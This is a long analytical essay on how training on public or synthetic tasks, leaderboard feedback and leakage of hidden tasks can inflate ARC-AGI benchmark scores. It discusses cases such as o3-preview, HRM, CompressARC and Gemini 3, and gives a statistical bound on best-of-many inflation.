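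The Foundation's direct evidence is that Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code without being told it. The model had therefore probably trained on ARC material, but that material could have been the public tasks alone. The claim about millions of generated puzzles is an inference, based on the method being simple and suited to ARC's checkable answers, and on laboratories having the money and a motive to use it.

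Chollet and colleagues still see meaning in the resulting scores. Older language models also had access to public ARC tasks and gained little from them. Reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from their training, which the Foundation considers genuine progress. For a more capable model, each practised puzzle covers a wider range of hidden ones, so the same practice produces a larger c. Ability and preparation then both contribute to the score, and it becomes even harder to tell how much is due to each.

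A private test set protects a benchmark only if practising on the public tasks leaves the private ones unfamiliar. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the public and private tasks are similar enough that a generator modelled on the public tasks also produces useful practice for the private ones. In response, the Foundation plans to make future private sets deliberately different from anything it publishes.

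### The jump to 91.25%

Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest with a score of 91.25%. Faisal doesn't describe the training data but reports that all the winning solutions are open source, so other researchers can investigate whether synthetic puzzles contributed much to the result.

A large improvement in 2026 didn't require a new collection of puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh's best result, 56.67% on the semi-private set, came from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general reasoning model that anyone can download. They removed parts of the model to save memory, using ARC training tasks to help choose which parts to keep, and gave it a tool for checking programs. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% when the Foundation ran it without the time limit or Nguyen and Trinh's additional training. Both scores are far higher than NVARC's, although NVARC's model was built only for grids.

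Better general models may therefore explain much of the year's progress. But a company may have trained its general model on ARC-like puzzles before competitors downloaded it. Even competitors who publish all their code may not know how much of this training the model had.

### The same method applied to games

The generate-and-verify loop can be used beyond grids. An ARC-AGI-3 game's own code checks whether the player completes the level. A level has no single correct answer, but a developer can train on the attempts that win in few actions.

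*ARC-AGI-3* describes how the Foundation tests its own games automatically, and a developer could filter practice games similarly. One test plays up to a million random moves to check that a player can't win any level after the tutorial by luck. Inventing games is harder, and the Foundation's designers found that it was often more difficult than programming them. Each game has at least six levels and combines several mechanics, so a generator would add little coverage if it only rearranged walls and changed colours. It would need to invent mechanics, with only 25 public games as a guide.

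### Who deserves the credit

Li and colleagues ask whether training on 400,000 synthetic problems is cheating, and answer that the true training data is the 160 seeds. They compare the remixed problems to dreams, in which a learner replays and recombines what it already knows. On this view, BARC learns ARC from very little data but uses a lot of computing power.

Chollet's formula gives this argument some support because it does not penalize computation. But 160 is too low a count, because the method also drew on whatever GPT-4 had learned about puzzles and programming, and on a shared library that the researchers wrote. They chose the last 60 seeds by looking for training tasks that their earlier models struggled with. Their best system also used RE-ARC examples, which come from Hodel's 400 hand-written generators.

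A broader defence is that inventing good practice tasks is an achievement in itself. Nguyen and Trinh built almost 96,000 carefully checked tasks and saw no improvement, which suggests that inventing good ones is difficult. Good tasks are also useful to other researchers. When another group combined its own methods with BARC's two trained models, its score on the public evaluation tasks rose from 47.1% to 61.9%.

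However, the credit belongs to the people who designed the tasks, just as Chollet credited Thomas Evans with what ANALOGY solved. Li and colleagues largely concede this in their list of limitations. Their system doesn't become a better learner by solving new problems, and it starts from knowledge that they encoded by hand. They would find it more compelling if the system discovered that knowledge itself.

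That reply becomes weaker as machines invent more of the tasks. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports a related exchange about Poetiq, whose software directs a language model to write and test a program for each ARC task. When an observer objected that the approach was specific to ARC, Poetiq answered that the solver is specialised but the system behind it is meant for general use. If a system could invent its own exercises in an unfamiliar domain and improve by doing them, inventing them would be part of how it learns, and the system would deserve credit for it.

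Evidence for this would have to come from a domain that the builders hadn't prepared for. ARC scores can't provide it, because people have spent years preparing systems for ARC. Li and colleagues think their method would work in other domains where code can express the rules, with around 100 new seeds for each, but supplying those seeds would also be preparation by the builders.

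## Training on the public tasks

Developers can download more than a thousand real ARC tasks with their answers for free, so they don't have to make imitations. People often call any use of these tasks "training on the test", a phrase that covers four practices with very different effects on a score.

### Four practices under one name

The Foundation publishes the public training tasks for developers to train on. Chollet and colleagues describe them as an introduction to all the Core Knowledge that ARC requires. A solver trained on them still has to find a new rule for each hidden task.

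Training on the public evaluation tasks with their answers and then reporting a score on those same tasks is task-specific overfitting. A program could score 100% on them by storing the answers and looking them up. This is one of the two kinds of overfitting that the Foundation wants to keep off its official leaderboard for *ARC-AGI-3*.

A milder practice is to use the evaluation tasks only to choose settings. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) discloses doing this with the 120 public evaluation tasks. The system scored 76.11% on those and 72.9% on the semi-private ones, so the tuning probably inflated the public score only a little. The paper also describes a 94.5% score on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks as fully blind, saying that the system was designed without any ARC-AGI-1 tasks. That is doubtful, because the developers worked with ARC-AGI-2's public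 training set, and Chollet and colleagues say that 400 of the tasks in that set came from ARC-AGI-1.

A solver can also train on the demonstration pairs of the task it is about to answer. This test-time training is legitimate as long as the solver never sees the test answer, because a person gets the same information by looking at the demonstrations. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT used it to raise a language model's accuracy sixfold, according to ARC Prize, and reached 53% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks. On public tasks, however, readers have to trust that the builders kept the answers out of training.

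A developer can also train on ARC material by accident when it collects text from the web. The tasks have been online since 2019, along with programs that solve them and discussions of the answers.

### The dispute over o3

On 20 December 2024, the Foundation announced that an early version of OpenAI's o3, later known as o3-preview, had scored far higher on ARC-AGI-1 than any previous language model. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported scores on the semi-private tasks of 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 5%.

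The announcement also reported that OpenAI had told the Foundation it trained this model on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 of the 400 tasks. OpenAI gave no further details, and the Foundation had not tested a version without that training. OpenAI employees later said that these tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had done no extra fine-tuning for ARC on the finished model. These statements don't establish how OpenAI used the tasks in training. It might have included them once among billions of other documents, or it might have had the model attempt each one hundreds of times and rewarded correct answers.

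A forum post titled *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* accused OpenAI of turning a test of learning into a test of memory. It argued that most of the performance probably came from the ARC training, since OpenAI would otherwise have also published the score of a version without that training. That inference is weak, because a company might not repeat such expensive runs to answer critics. The Foundation later estimated that the two semi-private runs cost $2,680 and $456,000.

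A commenter replied that the public training set exists for training and that OpenAI hadn't used all of it. The hidden tasks have different rules, so some practice on the public ones should not be enough to solve them. The commenter also pointed out that nobody had complained about the previous champion, which trained only on ARC and kept training during the test.

The post's author withdrew the plain accusation, put "cheated" in quotation marks and apologised, but still objected that readers were comparing o3 with language models that, as far as anyone knew, had not been trained on ARC-like questions. The rules allowed OpenAI's training, so it was not cheating, but the objection is sound because the extra training may account for part of o3's lead.

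The Foundation said in its own announcement that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries, specialised for ARC, could score 81% on ARC-AGI-1's private set. That was close to o3-preview's result and shows how far preparation could raise a score. The Foundation still called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. This is plausible, because o3 was a general model and earlier general models had scored so low, but the ARC score alone couldn't establish it.

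Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who set a stricter standard. She wrote that a solver should need little specific training, whether on ARC in general or on the individual task. Test-time training is also suspect by that standard.

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 to the public, and the Foundation tested it again. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported 53% on the semi-private tasks at the medium reasoning setting, almost 23 points below o3-preview's lower score. OpenAI said that it had not directly trained this version on ARC, but the difference does not necessarily show how much training on the 300 tasks helped o3-preview.

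But the comparison can't support that reading, because much else had changed. OpenAI confirmed that the public o3 was a different model, which also accepted images. The company had tuned it for chat and other products, and didn't offer it with as much computing power as o3-preview had used. At the medium setting, the model returned no answer for seven of the 100 tasks, which the Foundation counted as wrong. Even with all seven right, it would have scored only 60%, so the missing answers explain at most a small part of the drop.

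Nor was the public o3 an untrained model. ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure likely, since the tasks were on the web. Measuring the effect would have required two copies of the same model, one trained with the 300 tasks and one without, at the same computing budget. (ARC Prize's April post also says that o3-preview trained on 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could include evaluation tasks. The December wording is more specific and probably the correct one.)

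The Foundation has since moved closer to the critics' position. It says the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard will focus on systems not specially prepared for the benchmark. It is unclear whether that would exclude a general model with a few hundred ARC tasks in its training data.

### What the Hierarchical Reasoning Model learned from

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM. The model had only 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 tasks, and scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set. Sapient attributed the score to a brain-inspired design in which a slow planning module directs a fast module that carries out the work. After the paper spread widely online, the Foundation decided to check both the score and Sapient's explanation.

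HRM's ARC-AGI-1 score held up fairly well on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reported 32% on those tasks, nine points lower than on the public ones, and 2% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. The nine-point drop was on the high side of normal variation, but the public and semi-private sets were not matched for difficulty. ARC Prize reasoned that a model overfitted to the public tasks might have fallen to 10% or less.

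The explanation did not hold up. ARC Prize removed or changed one part of HRM at a time and measured the effect on the public evaluation tasks:

| What ARC Prize changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Let the model revise its answer once instead of not at all | Up 13 points |
| Allowed eight passes over the answer instead of one | Roughly doubled |
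| Trained only on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations | Down from 41% to 31% |
| Made 30 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best result |

Repeated revision contributed a lot to the model's performance, unlike the brain-inspired modules, which contributed little. Most of the benefit came from using revision during training, which improved the model's first answer by more than 15 points.

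Sapient normally trained HRM on demonstrations from 960 tasks: the 400 public training tasks, 160 tasks from ConceptARC (a related set of puzzles), and the 400 public evaluation tasks on which it then tested the model. When ARC Prize dropped the 560 public training and ConceptARC tasks, HRM kept about three quarters of its score. Most of its ability therefore came from demonstrations of the tasks it was tested on, rather than from skills it had learned on other puzzles.

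HRM had to train on those demonstrations because it did not receive them with the test input, as a language model does in its prompt. It received only a single input grid and a code number that stood for the task and for any rotation or recolouring. It had to learn during training which rule belonged to which number, so it could not solve a task whose number was new to it. For the semi-private test, the Foundation had to train and test the model in one run, which took over nine hours.

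HRM never trained on the answers to the test inputs, and ARC Prize stated that there was no data leakage. The model inferred a rule from a few examples and stored it in its weights, and ARC tests the ability to infer such rules. ARC Prize's description of this as memorising solutions to the specific evaluation tasks therefore makes it sound worse than it was. The same procedure still scored 32% on the hidden tasks.

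Still, HRM trained on the demonstrations of all 400 evaluation tasks together, so practice on one task could help with another. ARC Prize didn't have time to train a separate model for each task, but speculated that doing so would give a score close to the 21% it attributed to CompressARC, which trains on each task separately.

### CompressARC: learning from one puzzle

Liao and Gu (2025) report in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* that CompressARC solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks and 34.75% of its public training tasks. The 20–34% range that Chollet and colleagues give therefore combines results from two public sets. The network has 76,000 parameters and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle.

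The method treats a puzzle as data to compress. Suppose someone had to write the shortest possible program that prints all the puzzle's grids, including the missing one, which they could fill in however they liked. A program that used the puzzle's rule would be much shorter than one that listed every cell, and the easiest way to fill in the missing grid would be to apply the same rule. Liao and Gu assume that the shortest program usually fills in the right answer.

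Searching through all possible programs would take far too long, so CompressARC uses a neural network that turns random noise into grids. For each puzzle, training adjusts the network and the distribution of the noise to minimise

$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(N(\mu,\Sigma)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big) + \text{cross-entropy}(\text{network output},\ \text{known grids})$$

The first term measures how much information about the puzzle the noise has to carry, where μ and Σ are the mean and spread of the noise's distribution. The second measures how much more information is needed to correct the network's errors on the known grids. The missing grid doesn't appear in the formula, so the network can fill it with whatever follows from its compact description of the others.

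In one puzzle, the solver has to colour boxes by position, with one colour for the top, another for the left and so on. After 50 training steps, CompressARC had copied the lines between the boxes. After 350, it had the right colour for each direction but did not yet give a consistent colour for the middle box, and by 1,500 it usually had the whole grid right. Liao and Gu examined the noise distribution and found that it encoded the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions, which is the same information a person would need to describe the rule.

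CompressARC is the clearest case of learning from a task's demonstrations alone, because Liao and Gu did not train it on any other tasks. But they did build a lot of prior knowledge into it. They designed the network so that rotating, reflecting or recolouring a puzzle changes its answer in the same way, and gave it operations that suit grids, such as shifting a picture by one cell. When they trained a more conventional image network, a U-Net, on the demonstrations of each test puzzle, it solved 0.75% of the evaluation tasks, compared with CompressARC's 20%. Most of that difference must come from CompressARC's design and its compression objective.

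The public training tasks also influenced CompressARC, though Liao and Gu write that they used them only to help engineer the network. Under Chollet's developer-aware standard, that counts as preparation even though the network never trained on the tasks. The standard also counts the programmers' knowledge of what ARC tasks look like in the case of a program that had no training data and searches through combinations of hand-written rules. Liao and Gu list that program at 40% on ARC-AGI-1's private set.

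### Small models trained on ARC alone

Several later systems kept the training on demonstrations and added other ARC material. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a simplified successor to HRM that uses a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, reports that it scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, both on the public evaluation sets. TRM keeps HRM's method of giving each version of each puzzle its own learned code. It also trains on 1,000 altered copies of every example, answers all the copies of a test puzzle and submits the most common answers. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that the altered copies and voting on the answers account for much of the released model's score.

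Vakde's small transformer gets about the same result without a special design. *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, which describes an earlier version, argues that training on the evaluation tasks isn't cheating because their answers stay hidden. Cognizant also used the evaluation tasks' demonstrations. Its 75-million-parameter model predicts four cells ahead instead of one, which raised its score from about 70% to 76%. The model also discards candidate answers that break a relationship common to all the demonstrations, such as a fixed ratio between input and output size. Eight such models together reached about 80%.

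*BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a 150-million-parameter model trained on a different mixture of data, including the public training tasks, ConceptARC and several collections of generated puzzles. The model scored 29.5% on the public evaluation tasks, taking less than a second per task on one graphics processor. Co-authors from two other institutions reproduced that score in what the paper calls an independent audit. Their report also covers ConceptARC and a hand-crafted set of tasks, but neither is a substitute for a verified score on ARC's hidden tasks.

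| System | Parameters | ARC material used in training | ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | Only the puzzle it is solving | 20% |
| *BDH-CQ* | 150 million | Public training tasks, ConceptARC, generated puzzles | 29.5% |
| HRM | 27 million | Public training tasks, ConceptARC, evaluation demonstrations | 41% |
| Vakde's transformer | Small | Public training tasks, evaluation demonstrations | 44% |
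| TRM | 7 million | Public training tasks, ConceptARC, evaluation demonstrations | 44.6% |
| Cognizant's model | 75 million | ARC-related data, including evaluation demonstrations | About 76% |

Every score in the table comes from public tasks. Such scores can drop noticeably on hidden tasks, as HRM's did when it scored 32% on the semi-private set. Cognizant's 76% is therefore not comparable with o3-preview's 75.7%, which came from the semi-private set. On the public evaluation tasks, o3-preview scored 82.8% with six samples per task, and Cognizant's eight small models came within about three points of that.

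These models got their results without having read any text, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks requires neither web-scale training nor a general model. A laboratory's score on the same tasks is therefore weak evidence of general ability unless we know more about how the model achieved it.

### Gemini 3 and the colours nobody mentioned

Unlike with these small models, outsiders don't know which ARC material large commercial models were trained on. But some of it showed in the output of Google's Gemini 3. When the Foundation tests a model on grid puzzles, it sends the grids as lists of digits and doesn't mention ARC or colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" while working on a task. ARC's public viewer uses those colours for 3 and 6.

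Coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Two different colours picked at random from ARC's ten would match both digits only once in 90 tries, and the model had no reason to think of colours at all. The pairing also isn't a general convention that the model could have learned elsewhere. In the standard colour codes for computer terminals, for example, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data is well represented in the model, enough for it to recognise the format from the digits alone. The evidence establishes that the model was exposed to ARC material, but not necessarily to the tasks themselves. It could also have learned the colours from programs that draw the grids or articles that explain solutions.

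The colours don't show that Gemini 3 had seen any hidden task, because the colour code is the same for every grid puzzle and anyone can learn it from the public ones. The colours also don't show whether Google included ARC material on purpose.

It is even harder to tell how much the exposure helped. The model may name the colours only because it learned to from ARC discussions, and doing so may not affect whether it finds the rule. But recognising an ARC task can also narrow the model's search to rules involving objects, counting or symmetry.

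*PotARCin* tested several recent models on ARC-AGI-1's 400 public training tasks, whose answers have been online since 2019. At a low reasoning setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 89% of them, and Kimi K2.5, an open model, solved 63%. A model that had memorised the answers would have solved nearly all of them, so exposure to the tasks doesn't amount to perfect recall.

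## Tuning entries against a reported score

Developers can't download the hidden tasks, but competition entrants learn their scores on them, and each score gives a little information about the tasks. Suppose a team's program solves 40 of 100 hidden tasks. The team changes how the program chooses between candidate answers and enters it again. The team keeps the change if the score rises to 42 and drops it if the score falls to 39. Some of the changes it keeps will help on any ARC task, while others happen to suit only these 100. After many rounds, the score overstates how well the program would do on new tasks. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting, because entrants adapt each entry to the scores of earlier ones.

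*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), one entrant's account of a different Kaggle contest, describes competitors discussing which operation their programs should assume by default in one type of arithmetic puzzle. One choice raised the score on the live leaderboard but lowered it on the tasks that decided the final ranking.

ARC entrants also work by trial and error. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes Sarbloh, a program entered in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest, and charts its successive scores on the hidden games. Submissions are grouped by their latest change, and a line marks the best score so far. The paper calls these scores an uncontaminated measure because the program runs offline on undisclosed games. That description fits a first submission, but later ones already reflect what the developers learned from earlier scores.

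Entrants may have to rely on the leaderboard to tune their entries. ARC Prize reports that one of the three teams it honoured at that contest's first milestone found that its own tests on the public games did not predict its leaderboard score well. The same team got its best result from a version with all its extra components turned off.

### Ten thousand scores from one hundred tasks

ARC-AGI-1 was especially exposed to this kind of tuning. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that its private set had consisted of the same 100 tasks since 2019. All four competitions up to 2024 used those tasks for intermediate scores, and entrants had received on the order of 10,000 scores. That figure is rough, since the 2024 contest alone drew 17,789 entries, though some may never have produced a score.

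A score out of 100 gives a team at most 6.7 bits of information, and usually far less because the team can predict it to within a few points. But the information accumulates with each score, and nobody can take it back. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which is about running contests in another field, cites ARC's 10,000 scores as an example of this gradual leakage.

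The program that won the 2020 contest, by an entrant known as icecuber, provides some evidence of how much the early leak mattered. It had scored 20% on the private set. When the Foundation introduced the semi-private set in 2024, the same program scored 17% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. The program couldn't have been tuned to scores on the semi-private set, which didn't exist in 2020. If the two sets were equally hard, the best estimate is therefore that the leak inflated the private-set score by three percentage points, but luck alone could easily produce a difference that small.

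Later entrants had more scores to learn from. The best score on the private set rose from 33% to 55.5% in 2024, but most of that rise probably came from better methods rather than from tuning to reported scores. Test-time training was a main technique behind the top private scores, and Akyürek and colleagues also used it to reach 47.5% on the semi-private set.

### How much luck could add

Statistics can put a ceiling on the inflation that comes from picking the best of many entries. Suppose k entries each have the same true chance p of solving a task, and the organisers score all of them on n tasks. The standard error, which is the typical size of the luck in one score, is √(p(1−p)/n). On average, the best score exceeds p by at most about

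$$\sqrt{2\ln k} \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

To see why, let X₁ to X_k be each entry's luck, measured in standard errors, and let M be the largest. For any positive t, e^(tM) can't exceed the sum of the e^(tXᵢ). If luck follows a bell curve, each term in that sum averages e^(t²/2), so e^(tM) averages at most k·e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms shows that M averages at most (ln k)/t + t/2. This bound is smallest when t is √(2 ln k), where it also equals √(2 ln k).

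With 100 tasks and a true skill of 50%, one standard error is 5 points, which gives these ceilings:

| Entries | Ceiling in standard errors | Ceiling in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 21 |

The ceiling rises quickly at first and then slowly as the number of entries grows. If the 10,000 entries were independent and each had a true accuracy of 50%, the best would typically score about 69%, close to the ceiling.

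Real entries aren't independent. A team's new version usually shares most of its code with the last one, and many teams start from the same published program. Suppose all 10,000 entries succeed or fail together on 80 of the 100 tasks. Luck can then make their scores differ only on the other 20, so the ceiling falls from 21 points to just under 10. Entries also differ in true skill, so the top entry usually leads partly because it is better.

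However, the formula assumes that the k entries were fixed before anyone saw a score. An entrant who builds each entry from the results of earlier ones can exceed the ceiling. Suppose she has two solvers, and each would solve a random half of 100 hidden tasks. Her first entry uses only the first solver and scores about 50%. Each of her next 100 entries changes the first entry by switching one task, a different one each time, to the second solver. The score should rise by a point for the 25 or so tasks that only the second solver solves. A final entry that makes all of those switches scores about 75%, but it would still solve only half of new tasks.

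Her program would have to recognise individual hidden tasks to do this, perhaps by the sizes of their grids, so it would be deliberate abuse. Ordinary tuning is milder, but it also combines many small changes that each added a point to the score.

*Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* cites work by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, who showed that a developer can overfit to a private test set in this way without ever seeing it. They proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, so a change that gains one lucky point produces no feedback. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed a related theory of reusable holdout sets, which are test data that can be queried many times and still give reliable results. One of their methods adds a little random noise to the results.

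Past Kaggle contests suggest that ordinary tuning usually causes limited overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) finds that live and final scores generally move in parallel over time, although both vary considerably. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared live and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But many Kaggle contests have thousands of test examples, so luck affects their scores less than it affects a score from 100 puzzles.

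### The 49% that brute force could solve

The old private set had a second flaw, unrelated to feedback: brute-force program search could solve many of its tasks. No single entry in 2020 solved more than 20% of the tasks, but Chollet and colleagues found that the entries together solved 49%. All those teams used some form of this search, in which a program tries combinations from a list of simple grid operations, such as cropping, reflecting and recolouring, until one reproduces the demonstrations.

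A brute-force solver doesn't use feedback from reported scores, so its hundredth entry would do no better than its first. It would also do about as well on fresh tasks of the same kind, whereas adaptive overfitting inflates the score on one particular set, so fresh tasks expose it. The 49% finding means that many tasks could be solved by a method that Chollet and colleagues consider uninformative about general intelligence, and new tasks written in the same style would have the same weakness.

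Chollet and colleagues also say that basic brute force could have achieved 49% in 2020 if someone had combined all the entries. A real combined program would have scored lower, because a solver has only a few attempts at each test input and the program would have had to choose which team's answer to submit. The figure still shows that brute force could solve about half the set.

For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation therefore removed from the evaluation sets every task that anyone had solved in the 2020 contest, according to ARC Prize.

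### A second hidden set

The Foundation now deals with the feedback by using the semi-private set for the live leaderboard and the private set for the final ranking. According to ARC Prize, each entry in the 2025 contest ran on both sets, but entrants saw only the semi-private score during the contest. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* sets out the same arrangement for 2026. Entrants can still tune to the semi-private tasks, but any lucky gains there should disappear in the final ranking.

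The second set matters much more than the extra tasks. Going from 100 tasks to 120 lowers the ceiling for 10,000 entries only slightly, from 21 points to about 20. Halving the ceiling would take 400 tasks.

Even when the final ranking uses new tasks, teams can choose the wrong entry if they go by the live leaderboard. In the other Kaggle contest, one model from *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* scored 0.844 on the live leaderboard and 0.860 in the final test. A published model that the paper used for comparison scored higher on the live leaderboard, at 0.856, but only 0.832 in the final test.

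Chollet and colleagues wrote that separate sets eliminate the risk of overfitting to the private one. That is true within a single contest, but less certain if the same private tasks are reused for several years. Kaggle scores every entry on the private tasks and normally reveals those scores after the contest ends. If the 2026 contest used the same 120 private tasks as the 2025 one, entrants could start from whichever published method had scored best on them. This would leak much less information about the tasks than the old system did, because entrants would see private scores once a year instead of after every change.

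### Live and final scores in 2025 and 2026

ARC Prize's 2025 contest page lists high scores for five teams. It doesn't specify which set the scores are for, but they presumably come from the live leaderboard. The final private scores come from the Foundation's report on the contest.

| Team | Listed high score | Final private score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giotto.ai | 27.08% | Not among the five prizewinners | |
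| NVARC | Not listed | 24.03% | |
| the ARChitects | 16.94% | 16.53% | −0.4 |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% | −2.8 |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% | −5.4 |

All three teams with scores on both sets did worse on the private set, which fits mild overfitting. But the evidence is weak, because for programs at this level, luck alone would make scores on two sets of 120 tasks differ by about four points. Some decline was also likely without any tuning, since a list of the highest live scores tends to include teams that had good luck on those tasks. The teams may also have changed their entries after ARC Prize compiled the list. NVARC's absence from the list suggests that it isn't the final version.

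Giotto.ai led the list but won no prize for its score. Teams must publish their code to win, so the missing prize doesn't show that its score fell. In 2024, MindsAI had the best private score but won no prize because it kept its code closed. NVIDIA's result doesn't provide another comparison of public and private scores either, because NVIDIA describes 24.03% as a score on the public leaderboard, while the Foundation lists the same number as NVARC's private score.

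Faisal and the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), both give final scores for 2026 but no live scores for the leading teams, so they don't show how much the leaders lost between the two sets. Yi-Chia Chen's 91.25% comes from the private set, so tuning to the live leaderboard can't have inflated it. Luck may have contributed a little. If the four teams that passed 85% were equally good, the best of them would typically score up to three points above their common level.

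### Feedback to AI laboratories

A laboratory could use the Foundation's tests as a competitor uses a leaderboard, by submitting several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best on the semi-private tasks. The ARC Prize testing policy states that its evaluations are not an iterative development tool and that companies should not expect repeated rounds of feedback.

The Foundation also bases each score on a single run, so a company can't ask for repeats until it is satisfied. If it could, the published score would be the best of k runs, inflated as the formula describes. However, a single run is more affected by luck than an average of several. The Foundation also often tests a model at several reasoning levels, and the company can still advertise the highest result.

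These rules allow companies to discuss testing with the Foundation. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as saying that the Foundation had "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" about how best to test its models. Discussing settings is different from submitting dozens of versions to be scored, and the Foundation may need such advice to run a model properly. But these discussions give a company some influence over its own test, which a competition entrant doesn't have.

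Verified scores are probably a minor source of overfitting for AI companies. A company receives a few per model, while competition entrants received thousands on ARC-AGI-1. Companies can learn much more from the public tasks, because they can score their own models on them as often as they like.

When outside developers ask the Foundation to verify a system, it checks for this by comparing the system's public and semi-private scores. It normally accepts a difference of up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limits vary because the public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1 and harder in ARC-AGI-3.

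Three points is a tight limit for two sets of 120 tasks. If the tasks were random samples, a system with a true skill of 50% and no tuning would exceed it more than half the time. Matching the sets for difficulty should reduce those false alarms, but probably not remove them. The Foundation verified the system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* despite its gap of 3.2 points. Its developer, Johan Land, blames the gap partly on the test conditions, because the semi-private run couldn't use function calls and OpenAI's interface was unreliable at the time.

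### Does revenue discourage overfitting?

The policy's requirement of $10 million in monthly revenue rests on the argument that paying customers push a company towards generally useful models.

The argument holds for very narrow systems. NVARC's model can output only grids, so nobody would pay for it as a general assistant. Without a rule like this, a small company could put an ARC solver behind a commercial interface and present it as a general model.

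Pressure from customers is a much weaker check on a general model with some ARC practice added. Customers would object if that practice made the model worse at writing or programming, but a few hundred puzzles, or even a few million, may be too small a part of its training to have a noticeable effect. The company would then have a better score to advertise, with little loss in the model's other abilities. A company with more customers may even be more tempted, since it can earn more from good publicity.

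The known cases also count against the argument. OpenAI and Google earn far more than the rule requires, but having customers didn't keep ARC material out of o3-preview or Gemini 3. The Foundation itself reported overfitting in leading commercial models, the kind its revenue rule admits.

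## Leakage of the semi-private tasks

Each time the Foundation tests a commercial model on the semi-private tasks, the company that runs the model could keep a copy of the tasks and train its next model on them. The Foundation takes this risk often. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 38 entries from 14 developers dated between 9 June and 20 November 2026, all with a score on ARC-AGI-2.

### Where a copy could remain

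For a grid puzzle, the Foundation's test program sends the demonstrations and the test input to the company's interface in a request. The Foundation keeps the correct answer. The model works on the puzzle on the company's servers, which return its answer for the Foundation's program to check. A game in ARC-AGI-3 needs a new request for every move, each with the current picture and a record of earlier moves.

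Several systems along the way can keep a copy. Companies log requests so that they can look for abuse, and some interface features store a conversation so that the customer can continue it later. A model with web search might put part of a puzzle into a query and so pass it to a search engine. The ARC Prize Foundation describes these safeguards in its testing policy:

| Where a copy could remain | Safeguard | Remaining weakness |
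|---|---|---|
| Abuse-monitoring logs and stored prompts | Zero data retention agreements with every company | The Foundation has to trust the company to delete the data |
| Conversations stored between requests | The same agreements | Some features may store data anyway |
| Company staff who help with the testing | Confidentiality agreements in some cases | A breach would be hard to notice |
| Search engines and other outside tools | No web search, and other tools off by default | The company may run its own tools out of sight |
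| Rented computers that run outside submissions | A code check for logging and unknown interfaces | One more company handles the tasks |

Zero data retention is the main protection against leakage of the semi-private tasks. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and that its staff cannot review them. However, OpenAI tells developers that some features may store data even under such an agreement, so the protection depends on which features the Foundation uses.

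That question arose in September 2026, when the Foundation ran GPT-6 Astra with software that preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. Under zero data retention, OpenAI ignores any instruction to store a response, so it presumably sends the reasoning back to the Foundation with each answer, in a form the Foundation can't read. The Foundation does call the reasoning "opaque", but doesn't explain where it is kept between moves.

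The Foundation also can't see what happens behind the interface. It gives models no tools, but concedes in *ARC-AGI-3* that a model could be using tools supplied by its developer.

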